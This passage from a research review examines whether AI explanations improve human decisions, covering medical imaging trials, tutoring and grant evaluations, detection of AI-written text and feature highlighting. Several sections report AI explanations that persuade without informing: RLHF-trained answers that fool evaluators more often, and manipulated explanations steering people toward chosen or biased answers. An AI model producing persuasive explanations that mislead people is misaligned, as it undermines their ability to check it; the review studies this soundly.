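The study also tested warnings about uncertainty. The system forecast staffing needs for the coming weeks, and one version added a shaded band around each forecast, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. Participants were very good at finding the days that needed action but poor at finding the days with the most or least certain forecasts, for which their average scores were between 0.28 and 0.50 out of 1. Even so, the bands reduced their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7, while their answers to the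 other questions were about as accurate as before.

A review of studies with clinicians, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment that separates the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the heatmap added.

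The improvement from the predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain of 0.8 percentage points from the heatmaps was not. Over 875 readings, that gain is about seven more correct answers. Since the heatmaps came last, practice could account for some of it.

The neurosurgeons may have ignored the heatmaps or already examined the highlighted areas, and a simpler heatmap could help only in the first case.

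Clinicians on a normal shift may disregard the prediction as well. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses, so we can learn little about the heatmaps from this trial. In an emergency department, a physician often has the patient's history, examination and blood results as well as the scan, and may have mostly decided before the model's output arrives.

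### When reasons make bad advice more convincing

In the dropout study, the written descriptions and bar charts changed people's decisions. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with a written description as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. (The odds of switching rise proportionally more than the chance of switching. For example, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises a 36 per cent chance to about 79 per cent.) Both estimates are very imprecise, with intervals of 2.0 to 21.7 for written descriptions and 1.2 to 20.7 for bar charts. Highlighting had no reliable effect, though all three formats carried the same kind of information.

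Across all formats, participants switched 48 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 14 percentage points. People with no experience of AI who read the written descriptions switched far more often, 76.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. They followed the AI more often after reading the text, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Among people with experience of AI, the same text produced rates of 51.1 and 36.9 per cent, about the same gap as for participants in general. With bar charts, the experienced group switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The researchers examined these small subgroups after the fact, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

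Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on their first choices to 72.3 per cent on their final ones. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 per cent, so participants could have done as well by copying it every time.

Persuasion is a particular worry with language models, which can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested such reasons in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round. They worked without AI help, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with both recommendations and written rationales from the model. The rationales sounded like reasoning, but they didn't describe how the model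 had reached its recommendations.

When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal for failing an objective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation about as often with or without a rationale. On subjective criteria, where there was no fact to look up, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale. The rationale affected experts as much as other evaluators.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, analyses 3,002 decisions. It reports that the rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality beyond what recommendations alone achieved. Evaluators were more inclined to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria, which suggests that they took coherence as a sign of accuracy.

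Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a still less favourable result from the newest version of the research, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators who read the rationales were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and they rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers say the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly departs from bad advice, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

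Following recommendations more often improves accuracy only when most of the overrides that disappear are mistakes. Suppose an evaluator who sees recommendations without rationales overrides ten of them, and five of those overrides are correct. If rationales lead her to drop six overrides, three correct and three mistaken, she complies more but makes the same number of errors. If she instead drops four correct overrides and two mistaken ones, she makes two more errors.

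The panel's judgement is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. Some evidence from the experiment also suggests that rationales can prompt scrutiny. In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's objective grounds for rejection were more likely to override its recommendation, particularly when they had rationales. But the researchers didn't assign people to click more, so evaluators who already doubted a recommendation may have looked harder for grounds to reject it.

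It is unclear whether more persuasive explanations do more damage. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment that varied how persuasive the written explanations were. None of the explanations meaningfully changed accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation didn't seem to matter. That result, like the finding that a random heatmap improved judgements of hotel reviews, suggests that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the answer.

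SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a paper by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, originally titled *The Persuasion Paradox*. People in the study corrected the AI's mistakes 16.2 per cent of the time when it gave a fluent written explanation and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In August 2026 the researchers posted a retitled revision that weakened this result. It kept both percentages but reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). A difference that large may well be real, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

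### Experts and lay people

People who know a subject should be harder to mislead with a plausible explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that tested this. Lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from pictures with an AI's prediction alone, with a language model's written explanation added, or with pictures of similar conditions.

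The written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right, raising their accuracy by 13.4 per cent. They also did the most harm when it was wrong, lowering accuracy by 21.1 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for the prediction alone. If these figures are percentage points, an AI with written explanations would improve lay people's diagnoses overall only if it was right more than about 61 per cent of the time. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers. Many explanations referred to features that were hard to see in the picture, and lay people had no way of knowing whether those features were there or what they meant.

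Physicians were better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 per cent with predictions alone and 17.7 per cent with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could be useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

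Being harder to persuade helps only when the advice is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it was specific and sincere and credited effort over talent. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied the answers and explanations, and the researchers arranged for it to be right on 16 of every 20.

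The table gives the percentage of responses that participants judged wrongly, split by whether the AI was wrong or right. The first row shows how people did on the same kinds of cases without seeing the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | AI wrong: tutors' errors (%) | AI wrong: lay people's errors (%) | AI right: tutors' errors (%) | AI right: lay people's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
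| AI's answer | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Answer and highlighted words | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
| Answer and written reasons | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Answer, highlights and reasons | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Lay people and tutors both misjudged, unaided, more than half of the cases that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong answer led them to make more mistakes, especially the lay people. Tutors were more sceptical of the AI, but they also overrode more of its correct answers. Averaged over all five conditions, lay people were right 74.7 per cent of the time and tutors 71.2 per cent.

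Written reasons made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlighted words had no significant effect in either case. For tutors, adding reasons to the AI's answer prevented about 0.8 errors on the 16 responses where the AI was right and caused about 0.4 on the 4 where it was wrong. The net gain was small, and reasons had no significant effect on overall accuracy. If the AI had been right on only 12 of the 20 responses, the same effects per response would have produced a small net loss.

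People took 6 or 7 seconds over each response when they saw only the AI's answer, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw reasons or highlights, so they hadn't simply skipped the explanations.

The tutors' scepticism in this study may not have come from expertise. Working alone, they were right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for lay people. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, and may have differed in other ways. Someone who is no better than a lay person at a task, and worse than the model, will usually make more mistakes by trusting their own judgement over the model's. Physicians judging skin conditions had more relevant knowledge for assessing the AI's reasons. Such knowledge doesn't always help, though: a biased model still misled the hospital clinicians.

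### Cases in which people did better

Annotations on brain scans seem to have helped in a recent trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each reviewed 50 CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They worked alone, with an AI's predictions, or with both predictions and annotations drawn on the scan. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time.

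When the advice was correct and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95 per cent interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who was right 80 per cent of the time alone would be right about 88 per cent of the time with this advice. Clinicians, especially less experienced ones, also rated the annotated output as slightly more useful than the plain predictions.

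This is a substantial improvement, but the comparison is with unaided reading, so some or all of it could have come from the prediction rather than the annotations, as most of the neurosurgeons' improvement did. It also applies only to correct advice, which leaves out any harm the annotations did on scans the AI got wrong. There is still some reason to expect annotations to work better than many heatmaps, because a mark on a suspected bleed shows the clinician where to look for something she knows how to recognise. Checking the mark takes time, though, and correct annotated advice made no significant difference to how long people spent on each scan.

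The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by overriding correct advice than by following wrong advice. That doesn't mean they were too sceptical in general, because an AI that is right on 40 scans out of 50 gives them four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A clinician who overrode 15 per cent of the correct predictions and followed half of the wrong ones would make 6 errors of the first kind and 5 of the second.

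Information about an AI's past performance can also improve decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating how well it had done on similar past cases did, most of all when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better.

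People can use a model's overall accuracy to judge how much to trust it on average, but not when to trust it. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of clear X-rays and 55 per cent of blurred ones, and three quarters of the X-rays are clear. Its overall accuracy is 85 per cent. A clinician who is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds would score 85 per cent by always following the model. If she knew its accuracy on each kind, she could follow it on the clear X-rays and use her own judgement on the blurred ones, scoring 90 per cent.

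She wouldn't need to know which feature the model relies on, or why blurring confuses it. This fits the earlier think-aloud study, in which people did best when they could see that the model had been wrong on similar cases. But it is difficult to decide which past cases count as similar. If the model fails because of a chest drain and the system matches patients by age and symptoms, the model's record on those patients might look reassuring.

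### Pooling the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Many of the experiments made more than one comparison, so the paper has 370 effect sizes, a figure that other papers sometimes give as the number of experiments.

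People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were more favourable in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The tutoring study had the same result, with neither group matching the AI's 80 per cent accuracy in any condition.

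Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to these results. This is limited evidence against explanations, because the experiments in the meta-analysis also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so a benefit in some settings could disappear in the average. Most of the experiments also came before language models that write fluent explanations were in wide use.

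The later review by Ud Din and colleagues seems more encouraging, but its results don't always isolate the effect of explanations. It covers 51 studies of clinicians using explanations for medical images, found in a search up to November 2025. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found harm. The review includes comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained predictions. It counts the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a benefit, although the heatmaps' contribution to that rise was not significant. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only 8 as having a low risk of bias.

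Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In the two studies where explanations helped, the researchers had designed them to discourage automatic agreement, in one by adding friction to the decision and in the other by presenting contrasting explanations.

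## Why pointing to a feature is not enough

A person can read an explanation, find the feature it points to and still draw the wrong conclusion, because they don't know which answer the feature supports. A cue is a feature that an explanation offers as evidence, and its direction is the answer that its presence makes more likely. Radiologists learn in training that a visible lung edge suggests a collapsed lung, but on less familiar tasks people often have to guess a cue's direction.

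*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task in which people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post. In one AI-written post, someone about to start a new job is "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests AI, or as informal, emotional language, which suggests a person. Both are fair descriptions of the same words, but the second would lead most readers to the wrong answer.

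### Cues that people read backwards

People bring their own ideas about direction to this task, and many of them are wrong. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people to pick out the AI-written texts among self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb pages. Participants in the three main experiments were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time. But they agreed with each other more often than chance would produce, so they probably shared some mistaken rules. The researchers compared the features that influenced people's answers with the features that distinguished the two kinds of text:

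| Feature | What people took it to suggest | What it suggested in these texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | A person |
| Long words | AI | A person |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| "I" and "my" | A person | Neither |
| Family topics | A person | Neither |

People could recognise the useful features when asked about them directly. A separate group marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive without being asked who wrote them. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for people who judged the source themselves. These texts came from older language models, so the same features may no longer help identify the source.

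In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Without feedback, participants were right 55.4 per cent of the time, and several were consistently wrong. Those participants seemed to notice a difference between the two kinds of text but to misread what it meant. Each person judged only 17 pairs, so a few of the low scores could be bad luck. But these participants were also right less than half the time when they felt most certain, which is hard to explain by guessing. People who learned the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1 per cent, and none of them were consistently wrong.

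In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) ran a randomised experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, testing whether it helps to show which way each word points. After a short tutorial, some participants saw a model's ten most important words highlighted in a single colour. Others saw the same words in red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one. Single-colour highlights did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no highlights (p = 0.67), while red and green highlights raised it from about 60 to about 70 per cent.

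The colours may have helped people by revealing the model's answer, so this result is not conclusive evidence that people need to know the direction of a cue. The model classified a review by adding up the weights of its words, so anyone who noticed whether red or green dominated could usually work out the model's answer without thinking about the words. Showing the model's answer as well brought no significant further gain, as one would expect if people had already inferred it from the colours.

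### Explanations that worked for a model but not for people

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 posts that people wrote on Reddit before ChatGPT was released. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real user. Three language models wrote explanations for some of these posts without being told who had written them. Each explanation was a short list of cues in the form "Look for informal emotive language". The lists included no verdict, because the researchers didn't want people to anchor on the model's opinion.

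On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the help of these lists. They were right 51.3 per cent of the time. They recognised 61.2 per cent of the human posts but only 41.2 per cent of the AI posts, so they called about 60 per cent of posts human whether a person or an AI had written them.

The researchers then had a language model, Qwen 3.6, play the part of a participant. With the same kind of posts and cues, it was right 76.4 per cent of the time. A developer who tested these explanations on a model would therefore have thought them much more helpful than they were to people. Qwen may be able to recognise AI writing without the cues, so its score doesn't prove that they contained the answer.

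### Training the writer on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model that writes the explanations, and to reward it when people decide correctly. Ideally, the writer would maximise

J_H(θ) = E_(x,y) E_(e∼π_θ(·|x)) E_(a∼P_H(·|x,e)) [ U(a, y) ]

where x is the post, y is its true source, e is the explanation and a is the person's answer. The writer is π_θ, a language model with adjustable settings θ. P_H gives the probability of each answer among people who see that post with that explanation. The utility U is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and each E is an average. J_H is therefore the share of correct decisions that people would make with the writer's explanations.

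Nobody knows P_H, and asking people to judge every explanation during training would take far too long. The researchers therefore used a simulator, S_φ, that predicts what people will answer. The training works like this:

1. Qwen 3.6 converts each post and its explanation into a list of 5,120 numbers.
2. Five small neural networks learn to predict the volunteers' answers from those numbers. The simulator's prediction is their average.
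3. The writer, another copy of Qwen 3.6, produces eight explanations for a new post.
4. The simulator estimates how likely a person would be to answer correctly with each explanation. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer so that explanations with higher rewards become more likely, and the process repeats with other posts.

The full training objective is

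J_RL(θ) = E [ log S_φ(a = y | x, e) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − γ len(e) ]

The second term penalises the writer for drifting too far from the original model, π_ref, and the third penalises long explanations. The constants β and γ set the size of the penalties. Because of the logarithm, the reward falls most steeply when an explanation is likely to mislead. A fall in the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the reward about five times as much as a fall from 80 to 70 per cent.

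The reward depends on the post's true source, which the writer never sees. To earn a high reward, the writer has to work out who wrote the post and then choose cues that lead people to the same conclusion.

The simulator's results also suggest that the volunteers were responding largely to the cues. Its error on new posts (measured by log loss, where lower is better) was 0.57 when it had the post and the cues, and 0.67 when it had only the post. Giving every post a 60 per cent chance of being called human would also score about 0.67, so the posts alone were almost no help in predicting people's answers. Adding the cues helped a good deal, though a better simulator might have got more out of the posts.

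### The randomised test

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,277 people to seven conditions and collected 14,789 decisions on 678 posts not used in training. The estimates below account for differences between participants and between posts.

| What participants saw with the post | Overall accuracy (%) | Human posts (%) | AI posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Cues from the untrained writer | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
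| The same writer, prompted with examples of helpful and misleading cues | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Cues from a writer trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Cues from a writer trained to classify posts correctly itself | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Cues from a writer trained on simulated people | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
| Cues from a writer trained on people's decisions | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

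The cues trained on people's decisions had a behavioural value of 13.6 points compared with the post alone. They beat the next best explanations by 8.6 points, and the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap (62.2 to 65.3 against 53.5 to 56.8). Most of that lead came from AI posts. All the other explanations made people better at recognising human posts, but none got them above 50 per cent on AI posts.

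The writer trained to classify posts correctly was right 85.6 per cent of the time by itself, but people who read its cues were right only 54.7 per cent of the time. The cues mostly failed to convey the writer's answers.

The experiment's conditions did not all run on the website at the same time, and they had between 38 and 350 participants each, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. The lead is probably too large for such differences to explain all of it. A bigger weakness is that no group saw just a model's verdict. Anyone who always followed the classifier would have scored about 86 per cent, well above the 63.8 per cent that people scored with the best cues.

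Shu and colleagues repeated the method on a second task, judging from a short US Congress speech whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They trained a new simulator on 11,615 decisions and tested the resulting cues with 480 people and 300 new speeches. People's accuracy was 50.7 per cent with the speech alone, 51.2 per cent with cues from the untrained writer prompted with examples, and 61.7 per cent with the trained cues. The method therefore isn't limited to spotting AI writing, though this test didn't include groups given preference-trained cues or cues trained on simulated people.

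### Why preferences and simulated people were poor guides

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare two outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce more outputs of that kind. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 such comparisons between explanations. The training produced explanations that people preferred to those from the untrained model 62.2 per cent of the time, but accuracy with the new explanations was only 54.0 per cent.

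For some AI posts, people compared two explanations, one pointing towards AI and the other towards a person. They chose the one that pointed the right way 50.8 per cent of the time, about what one would expect from people who can't tell who wrote the post. They did prefer longer explanations, choosing the longer one 58.7 per cent of the time when it had at least 50 more words. A writer trained on these choices could learn what people like to read, but almost nothing about which direction is correct.

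Preference training can also make people's judgements worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this training made a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. The share of answers that human evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on a question-answering task and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on a programming task.

Simulated people failed for a different reason. The researchers replaced all 21,263 human decisions with decisions by Qwen 3.6 and trained the writer in the same way. The new simulator predicted Qwen's answers very accurately, with a log loss of 0.15, but Qwen was much better at judging the posts than people were. A reader who already recognises AI writing can answer correctly despite a misleading cue, so the training would do little to remove such cues.

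A more capable model wouldn't necessarily be a better substitute for real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that more capable models did not, in general, simulate users more faithfully. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated how often AI agents succeeded with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

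Even the simulator based on real decisions overestimated how often people would be right when given explanations from the writer it had helped to train. It predicted 71.2 per cent, but the unadjusted result was 63.7 per cent. For the writer trained on simulated people, the prediction and the result were both 55.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning favours whatever the simulator rates highly, including explanations that it overrates. More training against the same simulator might therefore bring smaller gains than it predicts, so tests with real people are still necessary.

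### Are people using the feature or following a hint?

Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each explanation pointed towards AI or a person, without seeing the post. Words like "polished", "balanced" and "generic" suggested AI, while "typo", "slang" and "emotional" suggested a person. After the training on people's decisions, 81.4 per cent of the explanations for AI posts pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40 per cent for every other writer.

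People may therefore have been following a hint about the model's answer. Someone who reads "Look for neatly balanced contrasts" can guess, without looking for any contrasts, that the model flagged the text as possibly AI-written.

The numbers fit this account closely. In the original 21,263 decisions, people recognised an AI post 65.3 per cent of the time when the cues pointed towards AI and 37.3 per cent of the time when they pointed towards a person. Suppose that training changed only how often the cues pointed each way, and that people responded as before. Accuracy on AI posts would then be

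0.814 × 65.3 + 0.186 × 37.3 ≈ 60.1 per cent

The actual result was 60.8 per cent. For a writer whose cues pointed towards AI 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 48.5 per cent, and the best of the other writers reached 48.3 per cent. The change in direction is enough to explain nearly all the improvement on AI posts, even if people got no better at examining the text.

People also followed misleading cues about as often as helpful ones. On AI-written posts, they answered "AI" 65.3 per cent of the time when the cues pointed to AI, and "human" 62.7 per cent of the time when the cues pointed to a human. If they had been checking the cues against the post, they should have followed the misleading ones less often. The comparison is rough because people tend to answer "human" anyway.

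The wording of the trained cues gives another reason for doubt. The writer told readers to look for "conversational hedging" in one AI post and "self-corrections, hedging, and imperfect wording" in a human post. A reader who concluded from the first that hedging is a sign of AI would be misled by the second. Similarly, personal details were "structured self-disclosure" in the AI post and "highly specific autobiographical details" in another human post. In these examples, whether a feature suggests AI or a human depends largely on the adjectives, which the writer can choose to fit its own guess.

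Explanations can improve decisions without containing any information about what the AI relies on. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also trained a model of how people respond to explanations, using feature attributions shown with an AI's recommendation. They started from random feature scores and adjusted them until the behaviour model predicted that people would choose the desired answer. They did this without access to the AI, and the only constraint was that the scores had to add up in favour of its recommendation. The manipulated scores significantly improved accuracy in three of four tasks compared with standard attributions, and participants rated them as no less useful or transparent.

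Still, people may have used some of the features in Shu and colleagues' cues. If they had followed every hint, they would have been right on about 81 per cent of AI posts, but they were right on 61 per cent. Useful features also exist. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these people accurately detect AI-written articles and could point to the passages that revealed them. "Neatly balanced" might help a less experienced reader notice a real quality of the sentence and understand what it suggests.

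### How to tell the two apart

The same problem arises when researchers test whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's output. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe an extreme case in which the explanation highlights the first word of a text if the model's answer is 0 and the second word if it is 1. Anyone who spots the code can predict every answer without learning anything about the model. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by giving explanations during training and removing them for the test. The same method would also show whether Shu and colleagues' participants had learned anything lasting, but it could miss people who used a feature properly while it was pointed out and then forgot it.

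*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) keeps the explanation in the test but checks whether it gives the answer away on its own. It measures the benefit separately for explanations that do and those that don't, then averages the two results so that giveaways can't dominate the score.

A similar check would work here. Researchers could take the trained cues, remove any quotations from the post, and randomly assign people to one of these conditions:

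| What participants see | If they follow a hint | If they use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The post with its own cues | Accuracy improves | Accuracy improves |
| The cues without the post | Accuracy is about as high | Accuracy is close to 50% |
| The post with cues from another post by the same kind of author, naming features this post lacks | Accuracy is about as high | Accuracy falls |
| The post with the model's verdict and no cues | Accuracy is at least as high | Accuracy could be higher or lower |

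The third condition, in which the cues name features that aren't in the post, is the most informative. Suppose people recognise 61 per cent of AI posts with the proper cues and 45 per cent with none. If they still recognise about 61 per cent in the third condition, they are following the hint, but if they recognise only 45 per cent, they are checking the text. The result could well be somewhere in between, which would show how much of the gain depends on the feature. Independent raters would have to confirm that the features were missing, because descriptions like "balanced" are vague enough to fit many posts.

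The last condition is included to check whether people do better with the cues than with a plain verdict. If they don't, the cues are an indirect way of giving a recommendation, and a plain verdict would be quicker to read and easier to question.

### When the model is wrong

Whether a person uses the feature or follows the hint matters most when the writer misjudges the post. Someone who follows the hint will repeat the writer's mistake, while someone who uses the feature has some chance of noticing that it is missing or that other evidence outweighs it.

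Even after training, 18.6 per cent of the explanations for AI posts wrongly suggested that a person had written them. If people responded to these explanations as the earlier volunteers did, they would recognise only about 37 per cent of those posts as AI, compared with 45 per cent for people who saw no cues. The average improvement would hide this loss because only a minority of the cues were misleading.

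They might not be a minority elsewhere. All the AI posts came from GPT-5.4, and both the training and the test used Reddit posts. Balanced contrasts may be common in one model's writing but not in the next's, and some people use them too. A teacher shown cues about the "smooth, progressively structured sentences" in a careful student's essay might conclude that the student had cheated. Milička and colleagues warn about such false accusations by overconfident teachers.

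Leaving out the AI's prediction may make these mistakes harder to catch. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, written explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, but participants could see the predictions and decide to override them. A reader who sees only "Look for" cues may not realise that the model has predicted a particular answer. Researchers also can't measure reliance in the usual way, because there is no stated recommendation to accept or reject.

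Someone could also use the method to mislead people deliberately. In separate experiments, Li and Yin chose biased targets, such as that men have high incomes and women don't, or that Black defendants will reoffend and white defendants won't. The manipulated explanations made people's decisions significantly more unfair in three of the four tasks, on at least one measure of unequal errors. People again rated these explanations about as highly as the real ones. Shu and colleagues' reward also depends on which answer is chosen as the target. They used the true answer, but the same training would work with any other.

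## Which features to show, and how many

A system that describes features in its own words can slant the description. A system that only picks out existing features, such as a lab value or a line from a patient's history, shows facts that the person can check. It can still mislead by leaving facts out. A patient's record may hold hundreds of facts, and a doctor has time to look at only a few.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, treat the choice of which features to show as a mathematical problem. In their model, an algorithm has access to every feature of a case and may reveal at most k of them. They call this highlighting, and it doesn't have to come with a recommendation. The person sees only the highlighted features, estimates the rest and makes a decision. The algorithm's designer and the person have the same goal, and both know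 how common each combination of features is.

### Two ways to read a selection

Suppose a screen shows a doctor one fact from a patient's record, a slightly raised temperature. She could assume the other results are typical of patients with that temperature. Or, if she knows the software always shows the most abnormal result, she could conclude that the others are closer to normal.

Guo and Spiess call the first doctor naive and the second sophisticated. Let X be the full list of features, I the set that the algorithm shows, x_I the values of those features and σ the rule that chooses the set. The naive reader's beliefs about the case are

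P( X | X_I = x_I )

and the sophisticated reader's are

P( X | X_I = x_I, σ(X) = I )

The extra condition is that the rule chose this set for this case. A naive reader doesn't need to know the rule. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two kinds of reader.

A small example shows how much the choice of features can matter. Three warning signs each occur independently in 10 per cent of patients. A doctor has to estimate how many of these signs a patient has, and the screen can show her only one of them. Her error is the squared difference between her estimate and the true number, averaged over patients.

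If the screen always shows sign 1, she knows whether it is present and counts 0.1 for each of the other two. An unseen sign with probability p adds an average squared error of p(1 − p), which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the two unseen signs add 0.18. The error is the same for both kinds of reader because the choice of sign never varies and so carries no information.

Now suppose the screen shows the lowest-numbered sign that is present, or shows sign 1 as absent if the patient has none. A naive reader still counts a total of 0.2 for the two signs she can't see, so she estimates 1.2 if the sign shown is present and 0.2 if it is absent.

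| Signs the patient has | Share of patients | Naive estimate | Squared error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0292 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.0097 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.0173 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 3.24 | 0.0032 |

The last column adds up to 0.059. A sophisticated reader knows the rule and can infer more from what she sees:

| On the screen | Share of patients | What she can infer | Estimate | Average squared error | Share × error |
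|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 absent | 0.729 | No signs are present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign 1 present | 0.100 | Nothing about signs 2 and 3 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.0180 |
| Sign 2 present | 0.090 | Sign 1 is absent | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Sign 3 present | 0.081 | Signs 1 and 2 are absent | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Her total is 0.026. Choosing the sign to suit the patient therefore cuts the error from 0.18 to 0.059, even for someone who takes the screen at face value. Understanding the rule cuts the remaining error by about half.

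### Rules that only some readers understand

A designer who could count on sophisticated readers could do even better by using the choice of sign as a code. If the patient has all three signs or none, the screen shows sign 1. Otherwise it shows sign 2 or sign 3, choosing one that is absent if the patient has one sign and one that is present if the patient has two. A reader who knows the code can always work out exactly how many signs the patient has, so her error is zero.

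The same code works badly for a naive reader. When a patient has one sign, the reader sees a sign that is absent and estimates 0.2. Her average error is 0.205, which is higher than if the screen had always shown sign 1.

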